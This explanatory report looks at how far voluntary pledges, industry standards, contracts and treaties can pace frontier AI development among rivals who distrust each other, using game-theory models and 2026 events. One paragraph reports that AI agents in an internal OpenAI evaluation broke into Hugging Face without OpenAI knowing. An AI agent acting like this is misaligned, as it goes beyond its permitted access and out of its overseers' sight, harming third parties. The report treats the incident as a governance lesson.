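# Can Industry Standards and Binding Agreements Hold Back AI Deployment When Rivals Distrust Each Other?

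## What is held back, by whom, and with what kind of agreement

Restraint in artificial intelligence means choosing not to train, use or release a system that one could, or doing so later or in a limited form. A company or government that holds back alone risks falling behind rivals that do not. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of "frontier" AI companies, which build the most capable systems, described this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They expect AI progress to accelerate once AI systems do much of the research. They wrote that competition strongly discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a pace for everyone at the frontier.

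The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they want the ability to brake if the need arises and did not ask for a stop or a pause. Signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints endorsements from both companies and an early count by Andrew Trask of 1,095 signers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They make up about 4% of the three workforces, and half of them worked at Anthropic. The letter is therefore decent evidence of the way many senior people see their own companies' incentives, but weaker evidence of what the average employee thinks. The signers also disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer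 of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he would rather have a plan than panic.

### Release, internal use and training

An agreement to slow down must specify what it restricts, and the obvious candidate is release. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, and release is deployment to outsiders, whether paying customers or the general public. Internal use is deployment inside the developer, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Training is the computation that produces the model.

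Companies held back at each of these points in 2026. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns about its capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model internally for research meant to make later models more capable.

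Rivals can check some of these promises far more easily than others. They see a release on the day it happens, and can usually buy access and test the product. Kwon and Casper list other signals from a release, including user reports, independent research and press coverage. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn about it when the company decides to tell them. Training is hard to see for a similar reason. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count early knowledge of a new pre-training run as sensitive business information, so developers have a good commercial reason not to disclose it.

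More openness would help, though it can backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel forced to speed up their own internal research. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. This protects the company's secrets, but rivals then have to trust the auditor.

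Internal use matters to a rival because companies use their models to write code, run experiments and help train the next generation of systems. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. The figure is self-reported and may be too high, but even a much smaller gain would let a company widen its lead while keeping a promise not to release anything.

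A limit on release can miss the danger as well as the competitive advantage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know at the time that this was happening, according to Fortune's (2026) account of OpenAI's technical report. The main driver was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI (2026) stated that it had never intended to release the model. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped the evaluation, even if every company had complied with it.

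Existing laws differ in how they treat models used only inside the company that developed them. The Next Web argues that the incident-reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act begin only when a company places a model on the market, which would exclude the model behind the breach. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They think its provisions suggest that it covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use and requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, but it leaves key trigger terms such as "extensively" undefined. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would require risk assessments for training and internal deployment as well as before external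 sale.

### Who promises, and what stands behind the promise

Promises of restraint differ in who makes them and to whom. Companies can promise one another, a company can promise a state (or receive orders from it), and states can promise one another. Promises also differ in what a party loses by breaking them. If only its reputation is at stake, it suffers embarrassment and perhaps loses some customers and staff. A contract lets the other side sue. Under a statute, a regulator or court can impose penalties. A treaty creates a duty in international law, but usually no higher authority can compel the parties to honour it.

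| Parties | Reputation | Contract | Statute or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with one another | Joint statements; most industry standards | A signed agreement with penalties | None, since companies cannot legislate |
| A company and a state | The White House Accord of September 2026 | Conditions in a government purchase | California's SB 53; the EU's AI Act |
| States with one another | Political declarations | Rare | The Montreal Protocol; US–Soviet arms limits |

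Most of the promises that AI companies made in 2026 are backed by reputation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. At the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. A president's presence gives a signature some political weight but does not create a legal duty.

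An industry standard is more specific than an endorsement. It is a shared technical or procedural rule written by companies or a standards body, and it is binding only if law, contract or customers make it so. Pachocki proposed something of this kind in November 2026. He wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date, so developers have nothing to comply with yet. Companies could write such limits into a contract, but Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expects antitrust problems with any coordinated slowdown.

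"Binding agreement" here means any agreement that creates a legal duty, even if nobody can enforce it, as is often the case with treaties. The word "voluntary" can also be misleading, because a company that ignores a voluntary standard may lose large customers that insist on it.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sort instruments by who governs and by whether they apply when a technology is developed, when it spreads, or when people use it. They argue that governance below the level of the state fails when a company gains more from a harmful action than it loses from disapproval, which they expect with AI. They consider nationally enforced standards promising for deployment but less so for development, where a country that tightens its rules may fall behind one that does not. Their argument rests on incentives and historical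 precedent, and it predates the events of 2026. It is consistent with the fact that a national regulator can monitor what companies sell at home much more easily than anyone can monitor what a foreign laboratory trains.

### Temptation and trust

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe why rivals fail to hold back. In a game with two parties, each either holds back or advances. What a party receives is labeled C when both hold back, T when it advances alone, R when both advance (a race), and S when it holds back alone.

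Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on these letters for two governments, as part of a larger model of how long a pause can last. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at 4. If both pause or both race, they share control equally; if one advances alone, it takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% when neither advances, 20% when one does and 40% when both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

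- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan calls the figures illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Only their order matters for the argument here. The same letters can describe two companies if profit and market share replace strategic control.

The table shows one party's payoff; the other party faces the same numbers. It includes a variation on Gan's example in which only T changes, from 3.2 to 2.0.

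| | The rival holds back | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Advance** | T = 3.2 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2.0 (assurance game) | R = 1.0 |

With T at 3.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, advancing yields 3.2 and holding back yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and holding back yields 0.6. Each party therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by holding back. Both parties advancing is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither party gains by changing only its own choice.

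Lowering T to 2.0 produces an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. If its rival holds back, a party now gets a payoff of 2.5 by holding back and 2.0 by advancing, but if its rival advances, it still does better to advance. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the parties reach depends on their beliefs about each other.

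The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it, so reassurance achieves nothing and an agreement has to change the payoffs. A loss of 1.2 that falls only on a party advancing alone would turn this game into the assurance game. A legislature can impose such a loss on two companies under its jurisdiction, for example through fines. Nobody has that authority over two rival governments, so the terms of a treaty between them have to make compliance worthwhile. In the assurance game, each party already wants to keep the agreement if it can trust the other to do the same, so good evidence about the other's behaviour may be enough.

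It is not obvious which game AI companies are playing. The two games differ in whether a company would still defect if it knew that its rivals were holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) picks the prisoner's dilemma in its headline. But the July letter's complaint that nobody can slow down alone only establishes that R is larger than S, which is true in both games.

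In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, this is the preference of a player in an assurance game. But the statement is easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same, because it gains whenever its rivals hold back.

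The companies' actions are better evidence, and they don't fit either version of the table neatly. In both versions, it is a mistake to hold back while the rival advances, yet Anthropic postponed its training run without waiting for a matching promise. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after a security incident, and said that doing so hurt it competitively. A likely explanation is that a short pause hurts a company much less than the table's S suggests, particularly when the company has security problems to fix during it. These actions give little reason to think that either company would accept a long pause.

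The answer probably also depends on what the agreement limits. Gan's T is the reward for an advance that the rival does not respond to. A company that breaks a limit on release does so publicly, so competitors can respond with their own releases, which pulls its payoff down towards R. Breaking a limit on training or internal use may go unnoticed for months, so the reward for it stays high. The same two companies could then face an assurance game over release and a prisoner's dilemma over training and internal use.

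## Not knowing what rivals will do

In an assurance game, a company that wants to hold back if its rivals do may still race because it doubts that they will. Game theorists call this uncertainty about what others will do strategic uncertainty. It can persist even when everyone knows every payoff, because a company can't tell from the payoffs alone which of the game's two equilibria its rival expects.

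Uncertainty about what rivals will do is different from uncertainty about the danger. Two companies might disagree over whether a race carries a 4% or a 40% chance of catastrophe, and safety research could narrow that gap. A company can also be unsure of its rivals' capabilities, such as the quality of their unreleased models, which spies or independent testers could find out. Neither kind of evidence would show what a rival plans to do next month. In practice these uncertainties overlap, because a company that thinks the danger is small is less likely to stop.

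### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With the assurance-game payoffs from the previous section (C = 2.5, T = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6):

- Holding back is worth 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p).
- Advancing is worth 2.0p + 1.0(1 − p).

Holding back yields 0.5 more than advancing if the rival also holds back, and 0.4 less if the rival advances. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is on average at least as good as advancing when 0.5p ≥ 0.4(1 − p), or when p is at least 0.4/0.9, about 44%. In general, the threshold is (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)], where R − S is the loss from holding back when the rival advances and C − T is the gain when the rival also holds back.

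The threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff from holding back alone. If S falls to −1 and the reward for mutual restraint stays the same, the possible loss rises from 0.4 to 2.0 and the threshold rises to 2.0/2.5, or 80%. A company that would lose a few weeks of sales to a cheating rival therefore needs much less trust than one that would lose its market for good.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for choosing between equilibria, called risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a party that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or advance. At p = 50% and S = 0.6, holding back has an expected payoff of 1.55 and advancing 1.5, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant by a narrow margin. If S falls to −1, the expected payoff from holding back drops to 0.75, while that from advancing stays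 at 1.5. Mutual advance is then risk-dominant, even though each party would get 2.5 if both held back and only 1.0 if both advanced.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason for taking a belief of exactly 50% seriously as a benchmark. They used models they called global games, in which each party sees the payoffs with a small private error and knows that its rival does too.

For example, suppose advancing brings an extra gain of x whatever the rival does, and each company has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of x. If x is above 0.5, a company advances even when it is certain its rival will hold back. If x is below −0.4, a company holds back even when it is certain its rival will advance. If x were between these values and both companies knew it exactly, they would be in an ordinary assurance game with two equilibria.

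A company whose estimate of x is just below 0.5 would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a roughly even chance that it is above 0.5, in which case the rival will definitely advance. The company therefore advances. A company with a slightly lower estimate can predict this, so it advances too, and the same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates until x = 0.05, where a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to advance or hold back is indifferent between the two. The same reasoning, applied upwards from −0.4, stops at the same point.

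For any x between 0.05 and 0.5, both companies race, even though both would be better off holding back and neither would cheat on a rival it trusted. With S at −1, the cut-off drops to −0.75, so the companies race even at the original payoffs, where x is zero. Real executives are unlikely to reason through so many steps, but the example shows that tiny private doubts can rule out the better outcome.

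In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the same method to currency crises, in which speculators attack a currency if they expect others to. Their later work found an exception in which both equilibria become possible again if the parties share public information that is precise enough compared with their private estimates. An agreement is public information of this kind.

### When a rival may never stop

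Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described himself as a player in an assurance game at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this answer and pairs it with two remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic: "I would prefer that", and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. The pairing makes Amodei's position look closer to Hassabis's than it was. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Amodei made the first remark in agreement with a milder comment from Hassabis in a different session, that a slightly slower pace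 might be good. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, the second remark is about "geopolitical adversaries". Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. So he thought the harder problem was between states. Neither man risked much by making these statements, since nobody was offering them a pause.

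Fudenberg and Koh ask why coordination is hard if companies have these preferences. In their model, two companies improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While either company is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. The rate at which disasters arrive, called the hazard, depends on the leader's technology. Once both companies have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

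Fudenberg and Koh begin with the case where each company immediately sees when the other stops. The race then continues at least to the point where a monopolist would stop, and at most until the hazard has risen to match the rate at which further progress would increase a company's profits. A company that reaches this upper limit can stop without falling behind, because its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.

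One example shows how far apart these points can be. Progress increases the size of a company's market at a rate of 0.3, and a company level with its rival gains a further 0.5 by taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains, after about 3.5 units of time, so that is the ceiling. The floor is about 1.9. But two companies that could commit to a common stopping point would choose about 1.0, because taking market share from each other gains them nothing jointly and only the 0.3 counts. Even with perfect observation, the companies go much further than is best for them jointly, so an agreement could still help them.

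Companies learn about each other's internal decisions late. In the model, a company that stops first falls behind until its rival learns that it has stopped, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the news takes long enough to arrive, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If it arrives sooner, both companies eventually stop unless disaster strikes first, but each would rather stop second, so they may overshoot the ceiling while they wait for each other. The overshoot shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

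Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company is either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, and that neither knows which type its rival is. A company convinced that the danger is imaginary would behave like the crazy type. The outcome then depends on how likely each company thinks its rival is to be rational. The table applies their formulas to an example in which an uninterrupted race leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time, and news of a stop takes an average of two units to arrive.

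| Probability that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| About 9% to 17% | Either rational companies stop at once or nobody ever stops |
| Above about 17% | Rational companies can stop at once, and an endless race between them becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is the crazy type, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most 4.4%. But at those odds, there is a 75% chance that at least one company is the crazy type, which will never stop racing regardless of trust. The thresholds are low because a safe joint stop in this example is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance of cooperation is worth the risk. Companies that think they could survive a race would need more trust.

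### Why faster detection can backfire

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse. Companies can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it finds out. Faster detection encourages a company to stop first, since its rival will follow sooner. But it also undermines the agreed date, because each company loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait for that confirmation, neither will get it because neither will have stopped.

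In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping on the agreed date is worth 1.51 times the company's current rate of profit. If news takes four units of time to arrive, waiting for confirmation is worth 1.42, so a rational company stops as agreed. But if news takes two units, waiting is worth 1.53 and the agreement collapses. Every equilibrium is a race when the delay is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than that.

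This result counts against modest improvements in monitoring between parties that barely trust each other, but not against monitoring in general. With these numbers, the trap exists only when the perceived chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the companies directly from the middle row of the table to the bottom row.

The model also assumes that a company that stops cannot resume, although companies could resume after every real pause so far. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling no longer holds if stopping is reversible. Threats to resume could then support stopping earlier than the ceiling or sustain a race beyond it. Fudenberg and Koh are still working on this case, which is the closest to the weeks-long pauses of 2026.

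### Knowing how strong a rival is

Information about a rival's strength itself affects risk. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses his remark to illustrate how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. In the paper's model, accurate beliefs can also be dangerous.

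In the model, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Neither can stay out, so the model doesn't directly test whether they would agree to stop. Each chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety slows its progress. The winner then deploys the technology, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that ruins both states.

A state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from sacrificing safety, so the leader can be careful. If both states learn that they are close, each is tempted to sacrifice safety for a small advantage. The effect is strongest when the slightest lead decides the race. The leader's safety level, from 0 to 1, is then its lead in capability divided by "enmity", a measure of how much a state loses when its rival wins. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 can be completely safe. A lead of 0.45 brings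 a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then average over all the possible gaps between the two states. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads matter a great deal. In their main numerical example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. They also find that states are safest when neither knows even its own capabilities, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk, but no agreement could create that condition.

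Cold War cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Secrecy was harmful here because the real gap was large and in America's favour. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking rivals into a race. Public information also had different effects in different cases. The launch of the Sputnik satellite revealed a close contest and accelerated the American space programme, while the visible lead of the nuclear powers helped keep most other states out of a weapons race. The cases were chosen to represent one combination of gap and secrecy each, so they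 illustrate the theory but do not test it.

For AI companies, this means that the effect of a disclosure depends on its content. A report that a rival has paused training reduces strategic uncertainty, but one showing that its best unreleased model is only slightly ahead could prompt competitors to speed up development. This is another reason to send capability results to a regulator or auditor and publish only whether a company has kept to its limits.

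### Proving good intentions at a cost

A party can also try to change its rival's beliefs by doing something that an untrustworthy party would refuse to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines these "costly signals" for the US government. It uses "restraint" more narrowly than this report has so far. The United States would promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of rival states, so that they don't attack first out of fear. As with a promised pause, the other side has to believe a promise about future behaviour.

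They sort costly signals by when the party pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the party pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
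| Reducible costs | Now, with some or all of it back if it keeps its promise | Assets in escrow, held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals here. They distinguish a trustworthy state from an aggressive one only if the trustworthy state is willing to bear more of them. But an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack, since it could go on to dominate its rivals. It would bear the same costs, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its promise.

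Tying hands and reducible costs do better in principle, because a state loses more if it breaks its promise. Both face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, and other states may no longer be able to punish it. Its own voters may not want to punish it either if breaking a promise to an adversary benefited their country. The second difficulty Patell and Guest describe, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A government that sincerely promises restraint may lose office, or may want more power once domination is within reach.

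Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, though states have little experience with them and the sums might have to be enormous. They are more optimistic about cases where rivals doubt that AI would give the United States such dominance, or that the United States would want to use it. A modest reassurance might then prevent an attack, just as a modest rise in p is enough in an assurance game already near its threshold.

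Under the same classification, Anthropic's six-week training delay was a sunk cost, since the company could not recover the time whether or not it raced afterwards. The delay is evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a company planning to race would have refused to make it, and such a company might accept a six-week delay to gain a reputation as the responsible developer. A deposit that a company forfeits by crossing an agreed limit would be more convincing. The power shift problem should be milder for companies than for governments, as long as a company that has pulled ahead still has to obey the courts.

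### What an agreement can do about beliefs

In an assurance game, an agreement can work without any penalties. Because signing is public, each company knows the terms, knows that its rivals know them, and knows that they expect it to comply. This shared expectation may lift p above 44%, where holding back is in each company's own interest. Under Morris and Shin's exception, publicity can make mutual restraint possible again where private doubts had ruled it out. It can't guarantee restraint, because the companies may all expect the agreement to fail.

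The terms can also reduce how much trust the parties need. If a company may resume work as soon as it learns that a rival has advanced, it loses less by holding back alone. A clause that raised the payoff from holding back alone (S) from −1 to 0.6 would lower the threshold, which is how confident a company must be that its rival will hold back too, from 80% to 44%.

Signing an agreement is weaker evidence that a company will hold back than it appears, as Robert Aumann argued in 1990 about promises in games of this kind. A company that secretly plans to race receives a payoff of 2.0 if its rival holds back and 1.0 if its rival races too, so it will sign to encourage its rival to hold back. Rivals learn more from what a signatory does afterwards, if they can observe it.

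In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival more doesn't change its choice. Trust even increases the gain from advancing. With T at 3.2, a company gains 0.4 by advancing if it is sure its rival will race, and 0.7 if it is sure its rival will comply. An agreement that everyone believed in but that left the payoffs unchanged would therefore make cheating slightly more attractive.

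## When an agreement enforces itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to join and keep, given what the others will do, even though no outside authority can compel it to. Each party must do better by joining than by staying out (the participation condition) and, after joining, do better by keeping the terms than by breaking them (the compliance condition). Scott Barrett used this standard in 2003 to explain why some environmental treaties work, and Gan applies it to a pause in AI development.

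Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. A party gives up little by joining a loose pledge, but also faces little penalty for breaking it. Strict inspections discourage cheating, but they may be so burdensome that a party would rather not sign.

In the prisoner's dilemma from before, each party gets C = 2.5 when both hold back and R = 1.0 when both race. A party that advances alone gets T = 3.2, and one that holds back alone gets S = 0.6. Whether a party gains by joining an agreement to hold back depends on what happens if it refuses. If both would then race, the refuser gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less than it would get by joining. If the other party would hold back anyway, the refuser gets 3.2 and is better off not joining. A two-party agreement should therefore bind neither side until both have signed.

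The parties have to pay for monitoring out of that gain of 1.5. In Gan's model of two governments, an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than the smaller of the two governments' gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. Even when an agreement is possible, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the agreement still depends on each government expecting the other to comply.

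### How long cheating can stay hidden

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both parties break any agreement. Rivals that face each other every month can do better, because each can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose one party cheats, and the other discovers it after k months and then races permanently. Let d be the monthly discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 next month. At d = 0.97, a payoff a year away is worth about 69% of the same payoff now.

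If C, T and R are monthly payoffs, then:

- Keeping the agreement yields C every month, worth C / (1 − d) in total.
- Cheating yields T for k months and R from then on, worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + R·dᵏ] / (1 − d) in total.

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when C ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + R·dᵏ. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

dᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what a cheat gains each month before discovery, here 0.7, and the denominator is what it loses each month once the punishment starts, here 2.2. The right side is therefore 0.318, and at d = 0.97 the condition holds for any lag up to 37 months. In the assurance game, T is only 2.0, so nobody gains by cheating on a rival that holds back. The right side is then negative, and the condition holds for any lag.

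The three-year limit holds only if the cheat loses its advantage as soon as its rival responds, but an AI developer that gets far enough ahead might keep its lead for good. Suppose that each month of hidden cheating carries a 10% chance that the lead becomes permanent, after which the cheat receives 3.2 a month forever. The chance that a response can still end the lead after k months is 0.9ᵏ, so the condition becomes (0.97 × 0.9)ᵏ ≥ 0.318. The longest tolerable lag drops to 8 months.

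The table shows how this limit changes with the other numbers.

| Longest tolerable lag | No lead is ever final | 10% monthly chance that a lead becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs, d = 0.97 | 37 months | 8 months |
| More patient parties, d = 0.99 | 113 months | 9 months |
| Bigger reward for advancing alone, T = 5.0 | 15 months | 3 months |
| Monitoring costs each party 1.0 a month | 17 months | 3 months |

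Patience makes a great difference when leads can be reversed but almost none when they can't. Expensive monitoring shortens the longest detection delay at which the agreement still holds, because it makes the agreement less valuable and a party that cheats has less to lose when it collapses. An inspection system therefore has to speed up detection enough to make up for its cost.

The calculation assumes that payoffs stay the same from month to month and that discovery is certain and comes after a fixed delay. Random discovery deters better than a fixed delay of the same average length, because some cheats get caught early, while the punishment can still hurt them. With a 10% chance of a final lead, a 7% monthly chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, even though catching a cheat takes about 14 months on average.

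The calculation also assumes that the agreement has no known end date. If the parties knew which month was the last, each would cheat in that month, since no punishment could follow. Each would expect this however it behaved earlier, so it would have no reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, has the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A pause with a fixed end needs to be followed by something that a cheating party would lose, such as a place in the next agreement.

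### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The threat to race deters cheating only if the cheat believes it. With the standard payoffs, the cheat should believe it, because a party facing a racing rival gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Gan finds the equivalent condition for governments: a government that discovers a rival's secret advance in time restarts development if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and danger.

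Extreme danger can undermine this threat. In Gan's payoff example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one government advances and 40% if both do. If the second figure rises above about 53%, racing back is worth less to the victim than the 0.6 it gets by tolerating the cheating. The threat would then not deter a government that knows this. A more dangerous race therefore gives both sides more to gain from avoiding it, but also makes the threat to start one less believable.

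Punishing a careless rival can also slow down the developer who does it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of punishment, which could mean, for example, reporting the rival or refusing to share knowledge with it. In the model, if skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 33% to 78% chance of disaster, society would be better off with careful developers, but careless ones tend to win and others copy them. Punishment solves this problem across the whole range if it is severe enough to bring both developers to a halt.

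Han and colleagues also tested a strategy of starting carefully and then copying the rival's previous move. It did not improve safety in a short race for a large prize. Reciprocity works when there are many later rounds in which to punish bad behaviour, and a race that ends when someone wins may not have enough of them. In their model, unlike most AI race models, a disaster hurts only the careless developer, which should make caution easier to sustain.

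Even a party that is willing to punish cheating may change its mind. Once the cheating is discovered, permanent racing gives each side 1.0 a month, while a fresh agreement would give each 2.5, so both would gain by forgiving and starting again. But a party that expects forgiveness can cheat, gain an extra 0.7 a month until it is discovered, and then return to the agreement unpunished. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both gain from cancelling the punishment.

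One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. The cheat has to hold back alone for some months while the victim advances, and then both return to mutual restraint. The victim receives 3.2 a month during the punishment, so it has no reason to end it early. With a discovery lag of six months and d = 0.97, three months of punishment outweigh what the cheat gained. The cheat still prefers the punishment to a permanent race, because it receives 2.5 a month once mutual restraint resumes.

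For AI, this remedy has two serious drawbacks. While the victim advances, the world faces the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. And if a few months' lead could become permanent, the cheat would refuse to accept the penance. Penalties that don't involve AI development, such as losing a deposit or access to chips, avoid both problems if someone can impose them.

### Moving forward at the speed of safety

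The calculations so far treat restraint as a complete stop. Many proposals, including the July letter, call instead for a speed that safety work can match. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case. Two companies each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, they can change it at any time, so a pause need not be final.

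The new model adds a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once the company passes it, a disaster can end both companies' profits, as in the earlier model, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the company moves further above the threshold.

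A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability improves, with α larger than β. If the companies "pace", they advance together with the threshold at speed g and take no risk, while if they "race", both advance at full speed.

Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together, by (1 − g)(α − β). The price is the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk in an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as costly as the real, changing one. Joint pacing is therefore at least as good for the companies as joint racing when:

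effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the effective hazard has to be at least 0.5, and it is 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 times a company's current rate of profit, and racing is worth 0.34 times that rate.

This inequality compares two joint outcomes, but each company's choice depends on what it could gain by departing from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh find two cut-offs for that, which are 0.5 and 1.0 in this example.

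| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to (1 − g)α = 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not endless racing |

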